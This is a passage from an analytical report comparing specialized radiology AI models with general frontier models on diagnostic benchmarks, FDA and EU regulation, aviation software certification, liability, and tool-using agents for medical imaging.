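| Harrison.Rad 1.5 | 73.5 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Harrison.Rad 1, its predecessor | 71.0 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.0 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.0 | None |
| MedGemma, larger version | 18.0 | None |

The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026), calls Harrison.Rad 1.5 the only model to pass the new exam standard. That is true of its median score, but even the agent setup failed six of the 16 sheets. Its mean score was 74.8, well below its median, because it did very badly on some sheets. The mean's confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 26 marks between sheets, compared with about 11 for GPT-5.4. A hospital would want to know what kinds of X-ray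 caused the low scores.

Mall and colleagues also tried the college's older exam format, which it retired in 2025. Each sheet has 30 X-rays, about half of them normal, and a candidate needs 27 right to pass. Harrison.Rad 1.5 passed 24 percent of 70 mock sheets, and the general models again passed none. The agent setup passed only 16 percent, because it tended to describe abnormalities in normal X-rays. It also scored 46.6 percent on the company's own set of open questions, against 66.6 percent for the plain model, so it did best on the headline exam but not on these two tests.

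The gap was much smaller on multiple-choice questions. On 13,390 questions about the diagnosis, Harrison.Rad 1.5 got 82.0 percent right, MedGemma's larger version 79.3 percent and GPT-5.4 77.6 percent. GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead at identifying left and right (88.2 percent against 85.4) and on X-rays of the abdomen, though only 143 questions covered the abdomen. It trailed by 12 points at telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones, which a radiologist has to do for every patient.

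### How far to trust the company's test

Harrison.ai built the exam, estimated the pass marks, chose the judge and configured the competing models. It has not released the questions. In *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, Seah, the company's chief medical and AI officer, calls the result a useful stress test and "not the final word".

The pass marks probably did not help Harrison.ai. They came from the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how many marks a barely competent candidate would earn on each question and add up the estimates. When the company's radiologists checked some of them, they got a human pass mark of about 50 percent, lower than the 59 percent Mall and colleagues used. GPT-5.4's median was 35 percent, below both pass marks.

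The settings for the general models are a more serious problem. Mall and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off. They cut off Claude Opus 4.7's answers after 100 tokens, or about 75 words, while Harrison.Rad 1.5 had 300. A model that describes the image first may reach the limit before it names the diagnosis. A low limit can also leave models that reason before answering with no answer at all. In its own test of yes-or-no questions about medical images, SAIL Lab (2026) found that Kimi K3 could not answer at all within 64 tokens. With 256 tokens, about 10 percent of its answers on one set of X-rays were still unreadable.

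The length limit cannot explain all of Claude's weakness, because Claude also scored lowest of the three general models on multiple-choice diagnosis questions (59.9 percent), which take only a few tokens to answer. Gemini 3 Flash was Google's faster, cheaper model, not its strongest.

Mall and colleagues show two cases in which the general models could answer more freely. One was an X-ray of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. Harrison.Rad 1.5 named the fracture, GPT-5.4 and Gemini reported a soft-tissue mass, and Claude reported a break in a different bone. The other was a chest X-ray showing cancer that had spread through both lungs. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all suggested infection. Given the patient's history, Gemini and Claude recognized the cancer, but GPT-5.4 still reported pneumonia. The company picked these examples, so they show what kinds of error general models make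 but not how often.

Radiologists from Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital independently tested the previous model, Harrison.Rad 1, in a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that compared four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. Harrison.ai reports that every reader preferred its model's reports most often. Invented findings appeared in 5.7 percent of its reports, against 10.8 percent for Gemini 2.5, 19.3 percent for the radiology model MAIRA-2 and 53.8 percent for MedRAX, an AI agent for chest X-rays. Gemini 2.5, the general model, invented findings less often than two of the specialized systems, but readers chose its reports least often. Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 and has replaced it several times since.

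In a separate challenge that Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology ran in 2025, 113 participants judged reports without knowing who had written them. They rated 65.4 percent of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6 percent of radiologists' reports. A model that matched radiologists in this test would therefore still have about a fifth of its reports rated unacceptable.

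### Radiology's Last Exam

Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), a research group at Ashoka University in India, built a test that favors no company, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They collected hard cases from radiologists at several institutions and kept 50, each with a single clear diagnosis. They searched the web to make sure the images were not public. The set had 24 CT, 13 MRI and 13 X-ray images. For each case, the model received one image and had to reply with only the most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

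Radiologists scored 83 percent and trainees 45 percent. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30 percent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29 percent and OpenAI's o3 at 23 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1 percent. GPT-5's score barely changed with the amount of reasoning it did, which weakens the objection that Harrison.ai put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage by switching its reasoning off. But GPT-5.4 is a later model and may gain more from reasoning.

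Morton's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* reports that two of these models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had recently ranked highest of eight on Japan's certification questions for radiologists. A few months' difference in model versions cannot explain the gap in results, because both tests used the same two models. Datta and colleagues chose cases that separate experts from beginners, so their test measures performance at the hard end of the difficulty range.

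In November 2025, three months after the GPT-5 run, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 percent on the same 50 cases, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). With more reasoning, it averaged 57 percent over three runs. On an image showing appendicitis, GPT-5 had wavered between several bowel diseases and chosen the wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro located the swollen appendix, ruled out the alternatives one by one and diagnosed the case correctly.

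### Scoring confidence

By July 2026 the same laboratory had released a second version with 200 cases and tested 16 models on it. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the scoring. A model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

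With 200 cases and 2,000 points, a correct answer at full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. Suppose Model A answers every case at full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong. It scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. Model B has the same skill but answers "I don't know" in 60 of the cases it would have got wrong and 10 it would have got right. It scores 1,100 − 200 = 900, more than double Model A's score, although its accuracy is 55 percent rather than 60.

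A full-confidence answer with a chance p of being right earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1) points on average, so a model gains by guessing only when it is more likely right than wrong. Someone who answered all 200 cases at full confidence would need to be right in 75 percent of them to match the radiologists' score and in 69 percent to match Claude Fable 5's, which is a smaller gap than the raw totals suggest.

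Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, coming close to the radiologists, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognizing which cases to leave to a radiologist. The open-weight models, including those trained specifically for medicine, did much worse than the frontier models. They attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

A model is *well calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes ConRad, a method that trains for calibration by rewarding a model with ln(c) if its claim is right and ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, where c is its stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is p·ln(c) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − c). Setting the derivative, p/c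 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), to zero gives c = p, so the model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. ConRad's confidence scores for whole reports agreed well with clinicians' judgments. The method does not depend on whether the model is general or specialized, so the makers of current medical models could fix their poor calibration.

Calibration matters more when a model gives good explanations. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* summarizes an experiment in which people read scans with a language model's suggestions. Better explanations raised the odds that readers accepted a wrong suggestion by 71 percent, which would take a reader from accepting 20 percent of wrong suggestions to about 30 percent. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions. At the same error rate, a fluent general model could therefore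 do more harm than a detector that only draws a box, especially in a clinic without a radiologist.

### MedGemma against Gemini

Google makes both general and medical models, so it can compare them without an obvious commercial reason to favor either. The small version of MedGemma 1.5 has 4 billion parameters. Google built it from its general open model Gemma 3 and trained it on medical data that included about 283,000 CT studies, 168,000 MRI studies and 336,000 microscope slides of tissue. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives these accuracy figures, in percent:

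| Task | MedGemma 1.5 | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding conditions on CT scans | 61.1 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Finding conditions on MRI scans | 64.7 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Grading eye photographs for diabetic damage | 76.8 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Identifying skin conditions | 73.5 | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| Answering medical exam questions in text | 69.1 | 94.3 | 95.1 |

The CT result is a tie, because chance could produce a two-point difference on a test with 1,229 examples. None of the three models did well, since small general models without special medical training scored 53 to 56 percent on the same test.

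MedGemma, the small medical model, clearly outscored the general models on MRI scans and eye photographs. Part of its lead may come from having trained on similar images. The MRI test images came from the same network of US clinics as its training images, though Google kept the test cases out of training. Google also tuned the wording of its prompts for MedGemma and found that wording sometimes changed the scores significantly. The general models led on the text questions, as happened with Med-PaLM 2.

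In *Med-RADIO*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained one network to reproduce the outputs of five specialist vision networks, one each for ultrasound, CT, MRI, tissue slides and skin, and of one broad medical network. With only a simple classifier on top, the new network matched or beat the best specialist on four of the five kinds of image. It was almost 11 points better on thyroid ultrasound but about six points worse on tissue slides. Within medicine, then, a broader model can learn the specialists' skills without needing their original training data.

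### Tuned models on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on one task, is a cheap way for a hospital to get a specialized system. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (Callaghan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) compared fine-tuned models with frontier ones at checking whether software has lined up two scans correctly, which people usually do by eye. Doctors often combine an MRI scan, which shows the brain's anatomy, with a PET scan, which shows where a radioactive tracer has collected, and the two must be lined up first.

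The researchers took 52 correctly aligned pairs and made a shifted or rotated copy of each, for 104 test cases. They presented the pairs either by drawing the outlines of the brain's structures from the MRI scan on top of the PET scan, or by laying one semi-transparent image over the other. They then tuned two small models on up to 2,143 scanning sessions, using only the outline version. The models were MedGemma 1.5 and ResNet-18, an image network from 2016 with 11 million parameters.

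Both tuned models got more than 98 percent right on the outlines. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model on this task, reached 87.5 percent after seeing one aligned and one misaligned example. The decade-old network matched that score using only a small part of the training data. But when the researchers switched to the overlays, the tuned MedGemma answered "aligned" every time, which is no better than guessing, while GPT-6 Astra got 97.1 percent right. More training also made the tuned models worse at checking a pair of different MRI scans, probably because they had adapted too closely to the original task.

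The small model suits a hospital that always prepares its images the same way, and it lets the hospital keep patients' data on its own computers. If the hospital changes its image display software, it will have to test the model again and perhaps retrain it, whereas GPT-6 Astra would probably need only a new example.

In November, Cao and Peng (2026) found a different weakness in medical models in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*. They wrote 1,000 questions about CT, MRI, chest X-ray, heart-tracing and tissue images. Some were ordinary, and the rest tested whether a model would go along with an image of the wrong kind, a false assumption or a wrong diagnosis stated outright.

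Among models with 4 billion parameters, the general Qwen3-VL got 64.2 percent right and MedGemma 27.0 percent. Even the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma scored only 57.1 percent. The difference came mostly from the misleading questions. Qwen3-VL led by 64.8 to 51.2 percent on ordinary questions, but by 74.8 to 2.4 percent on questions with a false assumption. Medical training data usually pairs each image with a sensible question, so models trained on it may become less likely to reject a false assumption. When the question stated a wrong diagnosis, the best model got only 38 percent right. The only closed general model in this test was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results do not show how frontier models would respond.

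### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from which images a test contains. Harrison.Rad 1.5 reads X-rays but not CT or MRI, so it could not have attempted 37 of the 50 cases in the first Radiology's Last Exam. The company has 6.5 million X-ray studies. Seah argues that the gap is unlikely to close, because radiology skill depends on scans linked to reports, corrections and outcomes, and hospitals do not put these on the public web. Even a general model with excellent medical knowledge cannot reason about a fracture that its vision network has missed.

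Private data clearly helps, but its effect does not grow steadily with the amount. Google trained MedGemma on more CT studies than MRI studies, yet the model beat Gemini on MRI and only tied it on CT. Data quality, model size and the similarity between training and test images also matter. Developers of general models can license hospital data too. Harrison.ai's progress on the harder task has been slow. Its new model raised the median exam score from 71.0 to 73.5 and passed as many sheets as its predecessor. On the first Radiology's Last Exam, the best general model's score rose from 30 to 51 percent in about three months. The tests differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But Seah's argument depends on general models ceasing to improve at image reading without hospital data, and they have kept improving so far.

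The way a test reports results can also make the same difference in skill look large or small. The older UK exam format requires 27 correct answers out of 30 to pass. If each X-ray is an independent trial, a model that gets 85 percent right passes about 32 percent of these 30-question sheets, while one that gets 70 percent right passes about 1 percent. A model that passes no sheets may therefore still read most X-rays correctly.

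Written answers separate the models more than multiple-choice questions do. On the new exam format, Harrison.Rad 1.5 scored a median of 59 percent of the marks and GPT-5.4 scored 35 percent. On the multiple-choice diagnosis questions, they scored 82.0 and 77.6 percent. A list of four options gives a model hints about what to look for, and a model with broad medical knowledge can rule out some options without relying much on the image. Hospitals need written findings, so the gap on written answers is more relevant to them.

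Written answers are harder to mark, though. *Fluent but wrong*, a Harrison.ai article, gives the example of a 25-word spine report in which one word changes from "lytic" (bone has dissolved) to "sclerotic" (bone has hardened). RadFact, an automatic scoring method, still gave the altered report a perfect 1.00. On a public set of chest X-rays, Mall and colleagues' own automatic score put the small MedGemma ahead of Harrison.Rad 1.5 by 50.5 to 49.7 percent. A language model acting as judge put Harrison.Rad 1.5 ahead by 68.9 to 61.0.

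None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The newest general models in the diagnostic tests were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, from the summer of 2026. Results like these can go out of date quickly. In the alignment test, on the outlines with one example of each kind, OpenAI's best model went from 54.8 percent in July, close to guessing, to 87.5 percent in September. Checking whether two scans line up is much easier than diagnosing a disease, so diagnosis may not have improved as much.

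A fairer comparison would give Harrison.Rad 1.5 and the current general models the same unpublished X-rays, including normal ones. The general models would run with reasoning on and no tight limit on output length. Radiologists would grade the written reports and count confident errors separately. Harrison.ai has made its model available to researchers and invited outsiders to test it.

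## Approval for a defined use in medicine and aviation

Even if a frontier general model beat Harrison.Rad 1.5 in a fair test, its maker could not sell it in the United States for reading X-rays until the FDA authorized it as a medical device. The FDA authorizes a device for an intended use, based on evidence for that use.

The FDA infers a product's intended use from the seller's labels, advertising and other statements. A company that sells a chatbot for general use has made no medical claim, so the FDA has no specific medical use to evaluate. If the company claimed that the chatbot could diagnose any disease from any scan, it would need evidence for every disease and every kind of scan.

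Some software that works only with text does not need this approval. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude some software that advises doctors, as long as the doctor can check the basis for its advice. The exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images, which helps explain why doctors already use general models to answer questions but rarely to read scans.

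### One device through the 510(k) route

Most makers of moderate-risk devices use the 510(k) route, named after a section of US law. They must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the maker shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA calls a successful result *clearance* and reserves the word *approval* for a stricter process for high-risk devices.

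The first product of a new kind has no predicate, so its maker can ask the FDA to create a category for it. The FDA did this in 2018 for Viz.ai's software, which alerts specialists to possible strokes on CT scans. It has since cleared many other products in that category, triage software.

In September 2025 the Israeli company Aidoc applied for clearance of a product for CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. Its predicate, the existing device it was compared with, was Aidoc's software for spotting a tear in the aorta. The new product looks for 11 other conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and liver injury. The intended use stayed the same, because both products flag suspicious scans so that a specialist looks at them sooner.

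Aidoc tested the software on past scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists decided the right answer for each scan. According to the FDA (2026) clearance documents, each condition had its own test of 280 scans, about half of them positive. Some scans were used in several tests, so the study included 1,769 different scans. Sensitivity ranged from 94 percent for blocked kidney stones to 99.3 percent for spleen injuries, and specificity ranged from 95.7 to 99.3 percent. Aidoc (2026) reported average sensitivity of 97 percent and average specificity of 98 percent. The targets were 80 percent for each measure and a score above 0.95 for how well the software ranked positive scans above negative ones. The FDA cleared the product on January 7, 2026.

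The clearance is narrow. The software shows a low-quality preview marked as not for diagnosis, and it cannot remove a scan from the radiologist's queue or move it down. If it misses a case, the patient waits as long as they would have without it. That limits the harm an error can do and makes a test on old scans easier to accept as evidence.

Software that is highly accurate on each condition can still raise many false flags. Suppose one scan in 100 shows appendicitis. Among 10,000 scans, the software would correctly flag about 98 of the 100 cases and wrongly flag about 218 of the other 9,900, so fewer than a third of its appendicitis flags would be correct. If errors on the 11 conditions were independent, about 24 percent of scans showing none of them would get at least one false flag. The errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure. Aidoc says the product gives roughly a tenth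 as many false alerts as the best single-condition tools.

The test also suggests how much testing a broad claim would require. Aidoc needed about 160 different scans per condition, each judged by three radiologists. At that rate, a company claiming 1,000 conditions would need some 160,000 scans, and scans of rare conditions would be the hardest to find. A model that answers typed questions has no list of conditions from which to calculate such a total.

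### Listed claims on a broad base

Aidoc fine-tuned the software from CARE, its own foundation model for medical images, instead of training 11 separate programs from scratch. It then locked the software so that it would not change in use. Hospitals can run the software for the 11 new conditions together with software for three that the FDA had cleared earlier. In February 2026 the FDA cleared a second CARE product for four more conditions, including collapsed lung and large aortic aneurysm.

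This is absorption, because the hospital still buys triage software with a list of conditions, but a broader model runs inside it. The FDA judged performance on those conditions and did not authorize CARE for anything else. Aidoc still has to collect evidence for each new condition, but it can reuse the model, the software around it and an established predicate. But CARE is a domain foundation model, so these clearances did not bring frontier general models any closer to reading scans.

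Other companies have probably used foundation models in cleared devices without saying so to the FDA. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, links 14 cleared devices to foundation models or similar designs as of May 1. Only the FDA summaries for the two Aidoc products used the term "foundation model." Aidoc credited CARE for its rib fracture software, cleared in December 2024, but the FDA summary describes ordinary deep learning. Innolitics suspects that companies choose familiar terms to make it easier to show that their devices are equivalent to ones already cleared.

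The count is approximate because Innolitics inferred eight of the 14 from press releases, research papers or the number of conditions covered. One of them, Paige's prostate cancer software from 2021, predates the company's foundation model. Clearances have continued. In September the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, and *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as derived from a foundation model.

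### Generative models and draft reports

The FDA has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and none of them was generative as of September 2026, a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive. Aidoc's cleared products, for example, only flag scans and select existing images. GPT, Claude and Gemini are generative, so no frontier general model had clearance for any medical use.

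Some generative tools reach patients without a full FDA review. In 2024, Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its glucose sensors, and the company said it did not need to apply to the FDA. The FDA also runs a pilot program that lets companies collect data from real use before authorization. One participant, Limbic, offers talking therapy by phone with an AI voice. The agency does not review commercial chatbots, although many people ask them about their health.

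Companies need authorization to sell AI-written radiology reports, and several have received an FDA *breakthrough designation*. Aidoc received one for First Read, which drafts text about chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai received one in November for its report-drafting software.

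A designation gives a company more frequent advice from FDA staff and priority review of its application. It does not allow the company to sell the device, and the device must still meet the usual standard. Harrison.ai's software remains investigational. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that only 16 percent of designated devices have received marketing authorization, compared with two of its own four designated devices. That share will probably rise, since many of these devices are still in development.

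Harrison.ai reports that showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49 percent in a pilot study. In a separate internal test, the drafts included 63 percent of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Neither figure measures how often radiologists accept a false finding from a draft, which is the main danger of fluent text.

### The FDA's discussion paper

In a discussion paper published on August 18, 2026, the FDA asked 26 questions about generative devices. The agency acknowledged that its usual method, testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may not work for them because "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

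The FDA proposed rating risk on two scales. One scale runs from software that only informs the user, to software that directs the user toward an action, to software that acts on its own. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains the word "benign" would rate low on both, while a program that sets insulin doses without a doctor would rate high on both.

The paper's main idea for premarket testing is a *competency-based assessment*, modeled on how doctors qualify. A developer would first test the device on benchmarks for medical knowledge, safety and other skills. The developer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for example by running the device silently alongside doctors, having actors play patients, or conducting a clinical trial. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that these steps are essentially the verification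 and validation that device makers already do, under new names.

Regulators could eventually use a competency assessment to approve a general model for medicine without requiring a separate claim for each disease. Medical licensing examiners similarly test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and assume that the rest is about as good. That assumption is weaker for AI models, whose skills are less even. For example, Claude Opus 5 diagnosed well in KlinikeBench but used tools poorly.

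Developers of foundation models could file confidential information about them with the FDA in a *master file*, which device makers could cite with permission. Filing would be voluntary. It would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show the FDA that its own product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a device built on another company's model depends on that company's decisions about which requests to refuse and when to change versions. The files could help with this problem.

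The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit models that developers update often. Lenz notes that the FDA's device center has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *GenAI*, and their advice varied widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes testing for general competency and favors testing specific tasks under the intended use, such as gathering a patient's information or recognizing an emergency. The Chamber's members include device makers and foundation model companies, but this position would mostly help sellers of specialized products, who already work that way. The Chamber also warned that companies might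 design products around the borders of the FDA's risk categories if a small change in rating brought much heavier requirements.

None of this is policy yet. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and key guidance only years later. In the meantime, the agency set policy through individual decisions. If it does so again, the first clearance of a report-drafting tool could matter more than the new discussion paper, because later developers could use that tool as a predicate.

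### Shared computers in aircraft

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem earlier, when general-purpose computers began to replace specialized ones in aircraft. Airliners used to have a separate box for each function, such as navigation, displays or fuel management. The boxes were heavy, and each needed its own power, wiring and spare parts. Their main advantage was that a fault in the fuel computer could not crash the displays. On newer airliners, such as the Airbus A380 and Boeing 787, many of these functions are programs on shared computers, an arrangement called *integrated modular avionics*.

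ARINC 653, an industry standard from the 1990s, defines how an operating system keeps the programs apart. Each program runs in its own *partition*, with a fixed area of memory that hardware prevents other programs from changing. Each partition also gets a fixed share of processor time. For example, in every 100 milliseconds the displays might get 30, navigation 25 and fuel management 10. If the fuel program gets stuck in an endless loop, it uses up its 10 milliseconds and the operating system moves on to the next partition, so the displays still get their 30.

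Because of this separation, regulators can assess each program by itself. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, the amount of work required depends on what a failure could do. Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash, must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software must meet 26. Developers have to trace every piece of code to a written requirement and test it. DO-297, the guidance for shared computers, lets regulators accept the computer, each program and the complete installation in steps. An airliner's maker can then update the fuel program without repeating all the work on the displays.

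General hardware replaced specialized boxes, but approval still applied to each function. A frontier general model has no equivalent of partitions. One set of weights handles every task, so retraining the model to improve one skill may change all the others. Shared weights help translation models with small languages, but they also mean that an update to one function could require new certification tests of all of them.

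### Proving a small network safe

Neural networks also break DO-178C's link between code and requirements, since nobody can say which requirement a particular weight fulfills. For small networks, mathematical proof can substitute for this link. Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford demonstrated this in 2017 with Reluplex, a program that checks whether a network can ever violate a stated rule.

They tested it on an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original system looks up its advice in tables that take about 2 gigabytes of memory. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace the tables, which cut the memory to under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

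Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit computes max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. A unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output x. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can check whether any permitted input breaks the rule. But 300 units have 2^300 on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by leaving units undecided and considering the on and off cases separately only when it has to.

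Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that certain networks always advise a strong turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from a particular side. They also found an input, which ordinary testing might have missed, that made one network break its rule. The proofs cover only the rules the researchers wrote down, and they are slightly weaker than proofs on paper because Reluplex, the tool that produced them, used rounded arithmetic.

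The method works because the networks are small, with about 13,000 weights each, and because engineers can state the rule in numbers. Later tools can handle much larger networks, but frontier general models are still larger by many orders of magnitude. Stating the rule is also an obstacle. An engineer can write "if the intruder is within this distance and angle, turn left" as a set of inequalities, but nobody knows how to do that for "give a pilot sound advice".

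Both main aviation authorities are starting with narrow systems. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes *learned* AI, which developers train and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. It favors introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. The EU Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine learning in 2024 and proposed its first detailed AI rules in November 2025. They start with systems that assist people or work with them under human authority. Developers have to define the conditions in which a system will operate and show that their training data covers them. This is feasible for a camera that recognizes runways but much harder for a model that accepts any question.

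### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates general models and high-risk uses separately, so a general model can face both sets of rules.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What brings them under the rules | What the model can do, with training compute as a guide | What the system is for |
| Main duties | Technical documents, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; the most powerful models also need risk evaluations and incident reports | Risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, and proof of accuracy and robustness before sale |
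| When the duties apply | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026; models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 | December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The original law set the high-risk dates for August 2026 and August 2027, but Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to delay them.

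Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act because EU device law already requires an outside body to assess it. The Act's rules for general models don't require a test of medical skill, so a developer can comply fully without showing that its model can read an X-ray. A company that builds a diagnostic product on the model has to provide that evidence. The company can demand documents from the model's developer, whereas under the FDA's proposal the developer could choose whether to share them. The Act mostly excludes aviation, and the EU will instead write similar requirements into its aviation rules.

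### Liability outside the stated purpose

If a hospital uses a general chatbot sold for office work to diagnose from scans, it changes the system's purpose and, once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, will take over the provider's legal duties. The original supplier will have to help by providing information unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so suppliers have a reason to forbid medical diagnosis in their terms. But the Act also counts advertising as evidence of purpose, so a company that forbids diagnosis in its terms and promotes it in its marketing may remain responsible.

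Apart from these duties to regulators, an injured patient can sue the supplier under other laws, and the supplier may be liable even for a use it did not intend. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. It also requires courts to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. Since millions of people ask chatbots about their health, a supplier would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen medical questions. The supplier cannot remove this liability to the injured person by contract.

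In the United States, a patient harmed when a doctor uses a chatbot is more likely to sue the doctor or hospital than the supplier. Courts judge doctors by the standard of care, whichever tool they used, and a doctor who relied on a chatbot against its terms of use would have a weak defense. The patient could also sue the supplier, but US courts have decided few such cases. Vaidya reports that provider groups want developers to be accountable, but those groups were commenting on products that the FDA regulates as devices. Their proposal would not settle who pays when a doctor uses a chatbot that its maker never offered as a medical device.

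## General models that call, train or are checked by specialized ones

Hospitals, carmakers and aircraft makers can also combine general and specialized systems. A general model can call specialized tools, a large model can train a small one for a single job, and a simple controller can supervise a complex one and take over when the system nears a safety limit.

### Calling specialized tools

A developer lets a general model use tools by giving it a written list of programs, with the purpose and settings of each. When a user makes a request, the model writes the name of a program and the settings to use. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the result as text. The model then calls another program or writes its answer. A general model can play strong chess by calling Stockfish.

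In *Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis*, Erdur, Scholz and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 24 tools for analyzing brain MRI scans. For example, when a doctor asks how much a tumor has grown between two scans, the model calls one program to remove the skull from the images and another to align them with a standard map of the brain. It then picks a neural network that outlines that type of tumor, and other programs match the tumors across the two scans and calculate their volumes. The scans stay on the hospital's computers. The model receives only text, such as the volumes, and pointers to the files.

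With the best setup for each model, 96 to 98 percent of answers about single scans and 91 to 93 percent of answers comparing scans over time were correct. People who checked a sample gave slightly lower scores. A run cost 5 to 20 cents.

The models added errors of their own. In one setup, separate copies of a model gave each other instructions and sometimes repeated steps, such as removing the skull from the images twice, which altered the images and spoiled the outlines. Gemini 3.1 Pro also picked the wrong outlining program in that setup, especially for patients who had already had surgery. When one patient's scans showed no tumor on two dates in a row, all the models reported that the tumor had disappeared. The correct answer was that nothing had changed.

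The tools also limit the result. GPT-5.4 made exactly the right calls in 64 cases, but 17 of those answers still contained an error. A general model may accept a tool's mistake that it would not have made alone. In an example from *Meissa* (2026), a model called a program to mark gastrointestinal tissue in an image that had none. The program marked a large area anyway, and the model changed its correct reading to match.

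Training can teach a model when to overrule its tools. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained a small general model to consult six specialized chest X-ray programs. For each X-ray, the model estimated the probability p that the patient had a certain condition and received a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the condition was present and 0 if not. An estimate of 90 percent received 0.99 if the condition was present and 0.19 if it was absent. The model gained another 0.1 for correctly overruling the majority of the tools and lost 0.1 for wrongly overruling them.

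| System | Average accuracy on six sets of chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 54.6% |
| Best single tool | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 75.0% |
| Majority vote of the six tools | 77.6% |
| Best medical language model alone | 78.9% |
| Small general model trained to weigh the tools | 82.2% |

The trained model scored 72.9 percent by itself, so the combination beat each of its parts. Consulting three tools gave almost all the gain. But these were old X-rays with known answers, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with doctors and current patients.

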